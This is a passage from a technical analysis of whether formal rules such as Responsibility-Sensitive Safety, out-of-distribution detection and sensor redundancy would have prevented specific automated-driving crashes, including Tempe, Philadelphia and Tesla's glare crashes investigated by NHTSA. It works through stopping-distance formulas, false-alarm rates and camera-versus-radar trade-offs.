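Philadelphia is a partial exception, because the stopped Elantra did eventually appear in the data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a rule that a car approaching along the road ahead must also have existed in the previous frame. The Elantra appeared 15 metres away, 0.4 seconds before impact, after a second in which the module recorded no vehicle. The data would have violated the rule at that moment, but too late for automatic braking, which needed at least 1.8 seconds to stop the car. The rule would have been more useful on recordings of ordinary drives. A program could have searched them for every stopped car that first appeared closer than the stopping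 distance, which would have measured Ford's problem without a crash.

Two papers from 2026 address the problem that a monitor itself depends on perception. In one, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues estimate from images how far a system is from breaking a rule. They measure the typical error of these estimates on recorded drives with known answers, then subtract a margin to get a lower bound that is correct with a chosen probability. The bound held at the promised rate on real Waymo driving data. But the guarantee requires the new drive to come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. Even then, a 95 percent guarantee allows the bound to be wrong on one drive in twenty, and a rare fatal encounter could easily be among those.

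Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that the modules which turn sensor data into logical statements are often "brittle". The researchers instead write rules directly about a network's internal representation of the scene. Their monitors agreed well with the true outcomes, but the tests used robot-arm tasks, not driving.

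### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car can also use proven driving rules. The best known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, whose chip had processed the images in the Williston car. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them.

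Its central formula gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*)

The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and the front one at *v*_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* for a response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car still covers. If the result is negative, the safe gap *d* is zero. When the actual gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake.

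For a stopped vehicle ahead, the last term disappears. If the rear car also does not accelerate while it responds, the formula becomes the ordinary stopping distance. At 72 mph, the Philadelphia Ford's speed, that distance is 59 metres with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 1 g. With more cautious values (a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 4), the safe gap is about 154 metres. Without other traffic, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 160 metres, so a car following this version of the rule would have had to react almost as soon as the Elantra came into view.

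*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, and proved that cars following the model do not collide with the vehicle ahead. The proof covers motion along the lane.

The safe-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the gap and the speeds from the object list. Between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the recorded data contained no vehicle, so there was no gap to compare with the safe distance. A car running RSS on those data could have obeyed the rule until the last half second. The result at Williston would have been the same if the truck never reached the object list. RSS also has rules for junctions, but they too depend on detecting the truck.

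RSS would also fail if it were given wrong speeds. In Tempe, Uber's software treated the pedestrian as static after every change of label except the last, which came 1.2 seconds before impact. A static object beside the lane is no threat to a car in it, so RSS would have detected no danger for most of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception errors with statistics, not with their proof about safe gaps. They distinguish a safety-critical miss, in which the car fails to recognise a dangerous situation, from a safety-critical ghost, in which it detects danger where there is none. They propose building several sensing systems that use different technologies and accepting the majority result. If each of three systems makes a critical error once in 100,000 hours, and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three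 times in ten billion hours. A developer could then test each system over hundreds of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole car over billions. This is a reasonable strategy, but it depends entirely on the errors being independent, which the proof does not help to establish.

Another approach is to build uncertainty into the rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, lists a variant called PURSS that accounts for perceptual uncertainty. A wider margin can make up for a poorly measured position, but the car can't apply one to an object it never detected.

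A stricter version of the rule would require the car to confirm that the road within its stopping distance is clear. Tesla's cruise control did not work this way at Culver City or Mountain View. With no vehicle to follow, both cars accelerated, on the assumption that the road is clear if no obstacle has been detected. An engineer could have found that assumption in the software without testing any camera. Removing it is harder, because the car then needs a detector that engineers can trust when it finds no obstacle.

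### Proving that a detector cannot miss

Bansal, Kim and colleagues set out to provide such a detector in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). They considered the neural networks in open-source driving software impossible to verify fully, so they analyzed an existing lidar algorithm that uses no machine learning. They derived strict limits on what it can detect and compared those limits with real sensor data.

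*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds a safety layer around the Depth Clustering algorithm, which calculates the slope between neighbouring laser returns, one above the other. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to vertical on the back of a car. The algorithm treats anything steeper than a set angle as an obstacle, whatever it is. Because each step is geometry, engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm always to detect it.

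A simplified version of the calculation shows the idea. If neighbouring beams are an angle *δ* apart, they are *D* tan *δ* apart at distance *D*. An upright surface is certain to catch two beams if its height is at least

*h* = 2*D* tan *δ*.

With beams 0.4 degrees apart, this is 0.4 metres at a distance of 28 metres and 0.8 metres at 59.

The guarantee covers less than a complete detector. It holds only if the laser pulses come back, which they may not do from dark or mirror-like surfaces, and if the ground is reasonably even. *Perception Simplex* also states that its model omits the features that reduce false alarms and those that draw boundaries around individual obstacles. Both matter in practice. For example, a filter meant to remove phantom obstacles can remove a real one after the verified step has found it.

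Field experience points to the same gaps. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a report on lidar perception for off-road vehicles, found that a newer ground-removal method correctly kept a mannequin and a vehicle as obstacles on uneven terrain, but dust needed a separate filter. The report adds that not all ground is safe to drive on, which was also true of the flooded road that a Waymo car entered in 2026.

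At Tempe, the car's lidar registered Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, so detection was not the problem. A safety layer that ignored labels and braked for anything in the lane could have helped. She was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was about 28 metres away. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at the 0.92 g that police measured at the site, the car needed about 25 metres to stop. The layer would therefore have stopped it about 3 metres short of her, but only if the layer could override Uber's braking limits and recognised at once that she was over the edge of the lane. How soon it recognised this would depend on where the software draws an obstacle's boundary, which the model does not cover.

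The method would not have applied at Philadelphia, because the Ford had no lidar. With lidar, the geometry would have been favourable, because a height of 0.8 metres would have been enough at the Ford's stopping distance and a sedan's body is more than a metre tall. The trailers in Florida would need their own bound. *Perception Simplex* calculates the bound for an obstacle that starts 27 centimetres above the road, the ground clearance of a sedan, but a trailer's underside is much higher, so many beams would pass beneath it.

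Certifying the neural network directly has been less useful. Robustness to small changes in an image is one of the best-studied properties of such networks, although Chechik (2020) notes that nobody has systematically defined "small". A robustness certificate does not help when the network already gets the original image of a white trailer wrong, or when glare has changed most of the pixels by far more than the certified amount.

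### Verdicts by crash

Formal methods do better on some of the driverless-car faults than on the driver-assistance crashes, because the driverless car's software had usually detected the relevant object. When Cruise's car hit the articulated bus, its software had detected the rear section but relied on a forecast that the bus would keep moving. The RSS formula instead uses the measured gap and assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake hard at any moment. It would probably have made the car slow down in time if the measured gap and speed were accurate.

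For the San Francisco pull-over, the rule to check would be the proposal that a car wait for human confirmation after a possible collision with a person. Cruise's design allowed the car to pull over after some collisions, so it would have failed the check immediately. The check would not have needed a model of lidar at close range, as simulation did. The rule was also foreseeable, because human drivers who hit someone have to stop.

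Waymo's school-bus fault came from two instructions that could conflict: wait for a stopped school bus, and do not hold up priority vehicles. A model checker could have found a situation in which both applied and the car drove off. This applies only if the car had recognised the flashing lights, which it may not have done in every later incident.

| Crash or fault | Most useful formal check | What decides the outcome | Verdict |
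|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Design check that history survives a new label | Whether someone states the property independently of the design | Probably caught |
| Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019 | Safe-distance rule | No reliable detection of the truck; the braking specification left out crossing traffic | Not caught |
| Culver City, 2018 | Check that the car accelerates only onto road it has confirmed clear | Needs a detector that can confirm this | Partly exposed; action uncertain |
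| Mountain View, 2018 | Same check | The car left its lane, and its designers had not meant it to detect the barrier | Not caught |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Search of recorded drives for stopped cars that appear too late | Ford apparently knew of the limit | Exposed at best, not caught |
| San Francisco, 2023: first contact | Safe-distance rule | The software lost track of the pedestrian | Probably not caught |
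| San Francisco, 2023: pull-over | Rule to stay still after possible contact with a person | The software had registered the contact | Probably caught |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Safe-distance rule | The rear section was on the object list | Probably caught |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Check for conflicting instructions | Whether the car recognised the lights | Probably caught |
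| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Safe distance from the pickup's measured position | Whether that position was accurate enough | Uncertain |

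## Would out-of-distribution detection have caught them?

Most formal rules about perception apply only to detected objects, and several of the driver-assistance cars detected none until it was too late. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can instead check the sensor data directly and flag whatever looks unfamiliar.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection would have caught few of these crashes, because most of the inputs were ordinary, such as a truck crossing the road, a stopped car at night, or a school bus. It would have been most likely to flag the pedestrian thrown off another car in San Francisco and the low sun facing a camera in Arizona. No published investigation ran an OOD detector on the data from any of these crashes, so these judgments are inferences. The main field evidence comes from a related monitor, Tesla's system for detecting camera degradation.

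### How the detectors score an input

A network that labels objects gives each possible label a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. The simplest monitor takes the highest probability as the network's confidence:

*s* = maxₖ [ exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) ]

Here *z*ₖ is the raw score for label *k*, and the sum is over all labels. If the raw scores for car, truck and pedestrian are 4, 2 and 1, the confidence *s* is 0.84. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, *s* is only 0.51, which may mean the object is unfamiliar. The conversion discards the overall size of the raw scores, so 14, 12 and 11 also give 0.84. A variant called the energy score keeps that information, but neither score helps when the network is confident in a wrong label.

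Other monitors use the network's internal representation of each input, a long list of numbers called features. Training examples with the same label tend to form a cluster. A distance-based monitor stores the centre and spread of each cluster, then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little.

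Engineers can train several networks for the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. If three networks label an object a vehicle and two label it a bicycle, the disagreement is a warning. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, such as classifying an occupied road as empty.

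Reconstruction monitors use a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. After training on ordinary roads, the network should rebuild them well and unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm. When the difference is averaged over the whole image, though, a distant obstacle barely changes it. At 59 metres, the distance the Philadelphia Ford needed to stop, the back of a car fills less than 0.2 percent of the image from a camera with a field of view 50 degrees wide and 30 degrees high.

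### Setting the threshold

Suppose engineers measure the network's confidence on 1,000 ordinary objects it did not train on, and the 50th lowest score is 0.62. A monitor that flags every object scoring 0.62 or less will flag 5 percent of ordinary objects. If the engineers then test 100 unusual objects and 60 score 0.62 or less, the monitor catches those 60 and misses the other 40. Raising the threshold to 0.85 might catch 90 of the unusual objects but also flag 200 of the 1,000 ordinary ones.

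The result also depends on which unusual objects the engineers chose. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from general photographs, sets its threshold to accept 95 percent of normal images. The share of unusual images that were wrongly accepted as normal differed by 16.8 percentage points between the benchmark's own collection and the hardest of the other collections compared. A monitor that reliably detects armchairs in the road may therefore miss many overturned trailers.

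### An unusual input is not the same as a wrong output

An automated car needs a monitor that detects perception errors, but an OOD monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have too often treated detecting unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for detecting errors. They call the inputs that a particular network handles correctly its scope, and propose judging monitors by how well they reject inputs outside it. Replacing the network changes the scope, even if the training images stay the same.

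Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem with brightened photographs. A network correctly labelled 93.7 percent of the originals, 80.4 percent at one level of brightening, and 37.9 percent at the most extreme level. It is unclear at which level the photographs stop being normal, and any cut-off is partly subjective.

By their figures, the network would make about 63 mistakes on 1,000 original photographs and 196 on 1,000 photographs brightened to the level where its accuracy is 80.4 percent. A perfect OOD monitor, which rejects every brightened image and accepts every original, would catch the 196 mistakes, but it would also reject 804 correct answers and let through all 63 mistakes on the originals.

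In a car, the 804 correspond to needless alarms and the 63 to missed hazards in familiar scenes. A better OOD detector would remove neither, because both result from how the task is defined. The exception is a kind of object that the network has no label for. Rejecting such an object is never a mistake, because the network can't label it correctly, but mistakes on familiar objects remain.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors on 27 sets of unusual images, using two network designs. They found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the one that is best at finding errors. The networks classified small pictures, which is much simpler than finding objects on a road, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a car's monitor would fail. The distinction between detecting unusual inputs and detecting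 errors still applies to cars, and later researchers have adopted it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision systems for landing aircraft, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a network's errors.

### Ordinary obstacles that the car missed

The two Ford crashes belong with the 63. Stopped cars and dark highways are common, so a large collection of driving images should contain many of both. In Philadelphia, the camera was working and had captured the stopped Elantra, but the software did not treat it as a threat. Monitors that check for damaged images or strange objects would find neither in such a case.

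A second limitation of many object-level detectors is that they score only objects the perception network has already reported. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) tested its method partly on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. It evaluated a detection only if the network gave some known label a probability above 0.4. This is a reasonable way to test whether a label can be trusted, but it gives no score to a truck that the network fails to detect.

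Out-of-distribution detection would have been slightly more likely to catch the truck at Williston than the stopped cars, because the side of a trailer was arguably outside what engineers had trained the car's Mobileye chip to recognise. A monitor that scored the whole image would not need the chip to detect the truck first. But trucks seen from the side are very common at junctions, so a monitor sensitive enough to flag this one would also have flagged many trucks waiting harmlessly in side roads. Nobody has published the training images for the newer vision system in the Delray Beach car.

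### What a 5 percent false-alarm rate means on the road

Researchers usually summarise a detector with a figure called FPR95, which papers define in two opposite ways. In *ALOOD* (2026), a study of lidar detection, an FPR95 of 20 percent means that the detector misses 20 percent of unusual objects when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers software that learns by trial and error, the same figure means that the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of normal inputs when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of anomalies.

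The recent driving studies mostly follow the first convention, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and lets the detection rate vary. *ALOOD* used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, and treated nine object classes outside the detector's normal labels as unusual. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing* used the same setting on BDD100K, but took its unusual objects from general photo collections. A high detection rate there may partly reflect how different those photographs look from road images.

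A 5 percent error rate would produce many false alarms because a car makes so many judgments. If it scores ten objects in each of ten frames per second, it would raise five false alarms a second, or 18,000 an hour, though most would be repeats. If it passes 1,000 different objects an hour and wrongly flags 5 percent of them, it would still raise 50 false alarms an hour, or one every 72 seconds on average. A monitor that scores whole images would raise false alarms for about three minutes of every ordinary hour.

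To get one false alarm in ten hours, the same car could flag only one ordinary object in 10,000. This is 500 times stricter than the usual test setting, and the monitor would catch fewer hazards, possibly far fewer. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a large benchmark of materials such as grains and wood pellets, found that existing detectors struggle when they must accept 99 percent of ordinary items instead of 95 percent, even when their overall scores look good. One method had an error rate of 57.6 percent on cigarette butts at the 95 percent setting. Detecting unfamiliar objects on roads is a different problem, but there is no evident reason to expect it to be easier.

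Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a false flag, five in a row would happen about three times in ten million. But real errors persist, because an object that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that two earlier methods wrongly flagged tree trunks in forests. A trunk keeps its shape, so requiring consecutive flags would not have removed those alarms. The paper's method avoided them and found armchairs, fallen branches and packages on the road. It scores individual lidar points, which makes it more promising for objects that the main detector misses, provided they look unfamiliar.

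### Tesla's monitor for blinded cameras

Tesla began removing the forward radar from its new cars in May 2021 and relied on cameras alone for driving. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk explained why to the site. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar had come to add more noise than information. His position was not absurd, given how often radar mistakes signs for obstacles. Electrek replies that suitable radars did exist, and mentions reports that Tesla's engineers had tried to talk him out of removing radar.

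As Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added a degradation detection system to new and existing cars through a software update. The system was meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver in time. The warning matters because the cars run Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise.

This differs from OOD detection in what triggers an alarm. Low sun occurs daily, so a fleet as large as Tesla's must have recorded it many times. A familiar scene can still leave the camera with too little contrast to show a person. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the monitor's training data, which implies that Tesla trained it on labelled cases of bad visibility. A typical OOD monitor, by contrast, learns only from ordinary data.

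On 28 November 2023, by NHTSA's date, a Tesla Model Y using FSD killed Johna Story, 71, on an Arizona highway. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that she had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed because of blinding sun glare. The Tesla hit her at high speed. Futurism describes footage in which the car drives into the low sun and veers left in response to a man waving it down, moments before hitting her. So the car apparently detected something but was still travelling fast.

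NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog or dust. When NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

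Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor either did not detect the cameras' degraded view or warned the driver too late. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The summary does not give their number or specify whether they are among the nine. These crashes connect the two failures because the monitor did not report the degraded view in time for the driver to respond to the vehicle that perception had missed.

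The investigation shows that the monitor failed in several real cases with common causes, but we can't calculate its detection rate from these crashes. If it warned a driver in fog and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. NHTSA also thinks the crash count may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar crashes.

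### The update and the engineering analysis

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented even those three, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds.

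NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. In the notice that opened EA26002 (2026), NHTSA raised concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The criticism of the updated version probably rests on Tesla's own estimate, because NHTSA wrote in the same notice that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

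NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, contains 24 requests. To show whether the monitor works, it asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, along with the thresholds Tesla chose. It asks separately how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A monitor could have an excellent detection rate and still alert the driver too late.

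The agency also wants to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away could still hear a chime. Tesla may have made the change because drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often. NHTSA also asks for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they caused, and for any resulting loss of correct detections.

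Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects hazards that cameras miss. That is a natural guess from the title, but the document is not public. Whether a second type of sensor would have helped in glare or fog is also a question about redundancy rather than out-of-distribution detection.

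Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", but not for the request for thresholds and error counts. No answers, recall or closure had appeared in NHTSA's known public filings by early December. The answers may never become public in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire 2025 response to a follow-up question.

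Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the cameras' trouble with glare. If this works as described, the monitor is less necessary in glare, but the claim does not cover fog or dust. A year later, according to TTNews, executives said that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address glare and was still working with NHTSA. The company has settled the lawsuit brought by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

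### What should the car do after an alarm?

The main advantage of a visibility alarm is that it can come before there is any obstacle to brake for. The car can then slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. If glare cuts that distance to 25 metres, the highest safe speed is about 45 mph, assuming a 0.2-second delay and braking at 1 g. Slowing gently from 70 mph to 45, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 5.6 seconds and about 144 metres, so an alert immediately before the crash would come too late.

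Handing the task to the driver is a weak response to glare. In Arizona, human drivers had already crashed in the same glare, and a Tesla driver who looked up at the last moment would have faced the sun too. The car should warn the driver early and start slowing down at the same time. Stopping in the lane would be dangerous, because the drivers behind cannot see well either. A driverless car has no one to warn, so it has to slow down and then leave the road at a suitable place.

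When a car detects a strange object, it should keep the object's measured position and speed, assume that it may move, and leave room for it. In Tempe, an OOD monitor that flagged Herzberg and her bicycle as unusual would probably have put her in "other", Uber's existing category for unknown objects, which the software treated as static. Her changing label was also a warning. A counter set to react to three label changes within two seconds would have gone off about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was still more than 70 metres away. Such a counter needs no model of what is normal, but nobody has published how often it would react to harmless objects.

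| Crash or fault | Was the input unusual? | Useful response to an alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Perhaps; a person pushing a bicycle | Keep her measured path and slow down | Possibly flagged, but not caught under Uber's rule for unknown objects |
| Williston, 2016, and Delray Beach, 2019 | Mostly not; a truck seen from the side | Brake, if the alarm also located the truck | Not caught |
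| Culver City, 2018 | No; a parked fire truck | Do not speed up | Not caught |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Perhaps; a damaged barrier | Slow down | Probably not caught |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | No; a stopped car at night | Brake | Not caught |
| Arizona, 2023, and similar Tesla crashes | Common conditions, but a poor image | Warn early and slow to suit the visible distance | Catchable in principle; Tesla's monitor failed |
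| San Francisco, 2023: first contact | Yes; a person thrown over another car | Brake at once | Possibly caught |
| San Francisco, 2023: pull-over | Yes; lidar detected only a raised leg | Stay still | Possibly caught |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | No | Leave a larger gap | Not caught |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | No | Keep waiting | Not caught |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | In its movement, not its appearance | Leave more room | Uncertain |

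OOD detection suits the first contact in San Francisco better than testing or formal rules do, because it doesn't require anyone to imagine the scene beforehand. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, a monitor would have had about two seconds to detect that the tracked object no longer resembled any pedestrian in its training data, and the automated car could still have stopped in time. A needless stop at less than 20 mph also does fairly little harm, so engineers could have set a sensitive threshold. The same threshold would be much harder to justify on a highway at 70 mph.

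## Would redundancy have caught them?

Nearly all the cars in these crashes had some redundancy. The Fords and the earlier Teslas had cameras and radar, the driverless taxis had lidar as well, and every driver-assistance car had a person behind the wheel. Uber's test car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit. Its radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before impact.

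A backup helps only if it can stop the car independently and still works when the main system fails. The car in the Tempe crash already had a second braking system, which would probably have prevented the crash or made it far less severe if Uber had not switched it off. In the driver-assistance crashes, the sensors tended to fail in the same conditions, and most of the drivers had stopped watching the road.

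### Brake for either sensor, or only for both?

Take a car with a camera and a radar. Under an either-or rule, it brakes when at least one of them reports a hazard. Under a both-required rule, it brakes only when they agree. If the camera misses a share *m*₁ of real hazards, the radar misses a share *m*₂, and the misses are independent, the car misses

- *m*₁*m*₂ under the either-or rule
- *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ under the both-required rule.

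The reverse is true for false alarms, where the both-required rule multiplies the two rates and the either-or rule very nearly adds them. The table uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect.

| | Hazards missed, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 100,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20 | 10 |
| Radar alone | 50 | 200 |
| Either-or | 1 | 210 |
| Both required | 69 | 0.02 |

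If this car passes 1,000 harmless objects an hour, the either-or rule makes it brake needlessly about twice an hour. Under the both-required rule, it brakes needlessly once in 5,000 hours, which explains the rule's appeal to manufacturers. But that rule misses more than three times as many hazards as the camera alone.

These results assume that the two sensors miss hazards independently. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 hazards are stopped cars on dark highways. The camera misses 18 of those 100 and 2 of the other 900, while the radar misses 45 of the 100 and 5 of the 900. Each sensor's total is the same as before. But even if their misses are independent within the dark-highway group, both sensors miss the same hazard in about 8 of those 100 cases (18 percent of 45 percent). The either-or rule therefore misses about 8 hazards in 1,000 instead of 1. The both-required rule misses slightly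 fewer, about 62 instead of 69, because more of the misses overlap.

Shared false alarms similarly weaken the rule that requires both sensors to detect an object. If one harmless object in 100,000, such as a metal sign with a large picture of a truck, triggers a false alarm in both sensors, the rule's false alarms rise about fiftyfold.

Sensors can fail together even when they have different weaknesses. A stopped car at night is hard for a camera to detect because of the darkness and hard for a radar to detect because the car isn't moving.

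### The radar signal in Philadelphia

Ford's automatic braking used a strict version of the both-required rule and needed the highest level of confidence from the fused camera and radar data. In Philadelphia, the radar probably detected the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact without support from the camera, and the car did not brake.

An either-or rule would have made little difference by then, since braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 72 mph to about 67 mph. The rule could have mattered more earlier, because the radar may have been receiving reflections from the Elantra for some time while the software discarded them as background. The published data cannot confirm this.

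A car can also respond in steps, slowing gently when one sensor reports a hazard and braking hard only when the other confirms it. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds would take a car from 72 mph to about 59. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 1 g, its stopping distance would fall from 59 metres to 40. If the hazard were false, the car would have slowed by 13 mph unnecessarily. Thousands of Tesla owners have reported slowdowns of about that size.

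### The cost of braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened its inquiry into unexpected braking after 354 complaints in nine months about recent Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). Drivers reported that their cars braked on highways without warning, often several times in one trip.

NHTSA's closing document, dated 29 June 2026, covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, nearly all from Tesla's records. A car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane (NHTSA, 2026). The deceleration therefore ranged from about 0.15 g, which is mild braking, to 0.9 g, which is nearly an emergency stop. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions or injuries and closed the inquiry because of the low demonstrated hazard, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

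This is decent evidence that a car can slow down moderately on weak signs of a hazard without causing many crashes. It is weaker evidence about full emergency braking, because the slowdowns came from cruise control and related functions, which NHTSA distinguished from AEB. Drivers could also cut the slowdowns short, and an empty robotaxi has no one to do that.

NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Cameras can evidently produce false alarms when there is no radar to check them against. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports of false braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity affects how many people complain, so these counts only roughly indicate how often the cars braked falsely. Still, such a large fall suggests that better software can remove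 many false alarms without an added sensor.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk argues that adding radar and lidar makes a car less safe because their readings sometimes conflict with those from the cameras. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Teslarati. He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that a solid-state lidar costs $500 and that all of Uber's partners combine it with cameras and radar.

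The invented numbers above give Musk's argument some support. Adding the radar to the camera raises either the misses, from 20 to 69, or the false alarms, from 10 to 210. A carmaker that combines a good sensor with a poor one under a crude rule can end up with a worse car.

But the disagreement does not create the danger. If the camera misses a stopped car that the radar detects, removing the radar ends the disagreement, but the stopped car is still in the road. The disagreement is also useful because it gives the automated car a reason to slow down. Software does not have to favor the same sensor every time. It can give radar more weight in low sun and the camera more weight when the object might be an overhead sign. Doing this reliably is hard, which is the strongest part of Musk's case.

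Adding more cameras does not solve the problem of poor visibility. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's Cybercab as having eight cameras and no radar or lidar. The extra cameras protect against one broken lens, but fog or darkness affects all of them together, as in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is still investigating.

Neither Tesla nor Waymo has settled the argument with evidence. Musk said that Tesla's safety improved after it switched to cameras alone, but Tesla was also changing its software, so the improvement may have had another cause. He also claimed that sensor disagreement is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways", but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, Waymo presented cases in May 2025 in which its full set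 of sensors had helped its cars avoid pedestrians, but Waymo picked those cases itself. A fair test would run both designs on the same roads and count misses and false alarms for each, but no such comparison is public.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

Uber's sensors were redundant, but the radar, lidar and cameras all fed one tracker and one planner. The tracker discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed, and the planner delayed emergency braking for a second. Extra sensors cannot make up for a fault in a stage they share. If the sensors together miss one hazard in a million but the tracker mishandles one in 1,000, the car still fails on about one hazard in 1,000.

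The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a separate collision-avoidance system with its own sensors and software that could brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety worked when a person was driving, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system drove the car. The Fords' automatic braking was a weaker backup because it relied on the same camera and radar as their cruise control.

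Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers took the car's known position and speed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In each one she walked in a straight line at a steady pace. According to the NTSB, the simulated system identified her as being on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

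In 17 of the 20 variations, the car arrived late enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path. At her pace of about 1.8 metres per second, a one-second delay would have given her time to walk almost the width of a car. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

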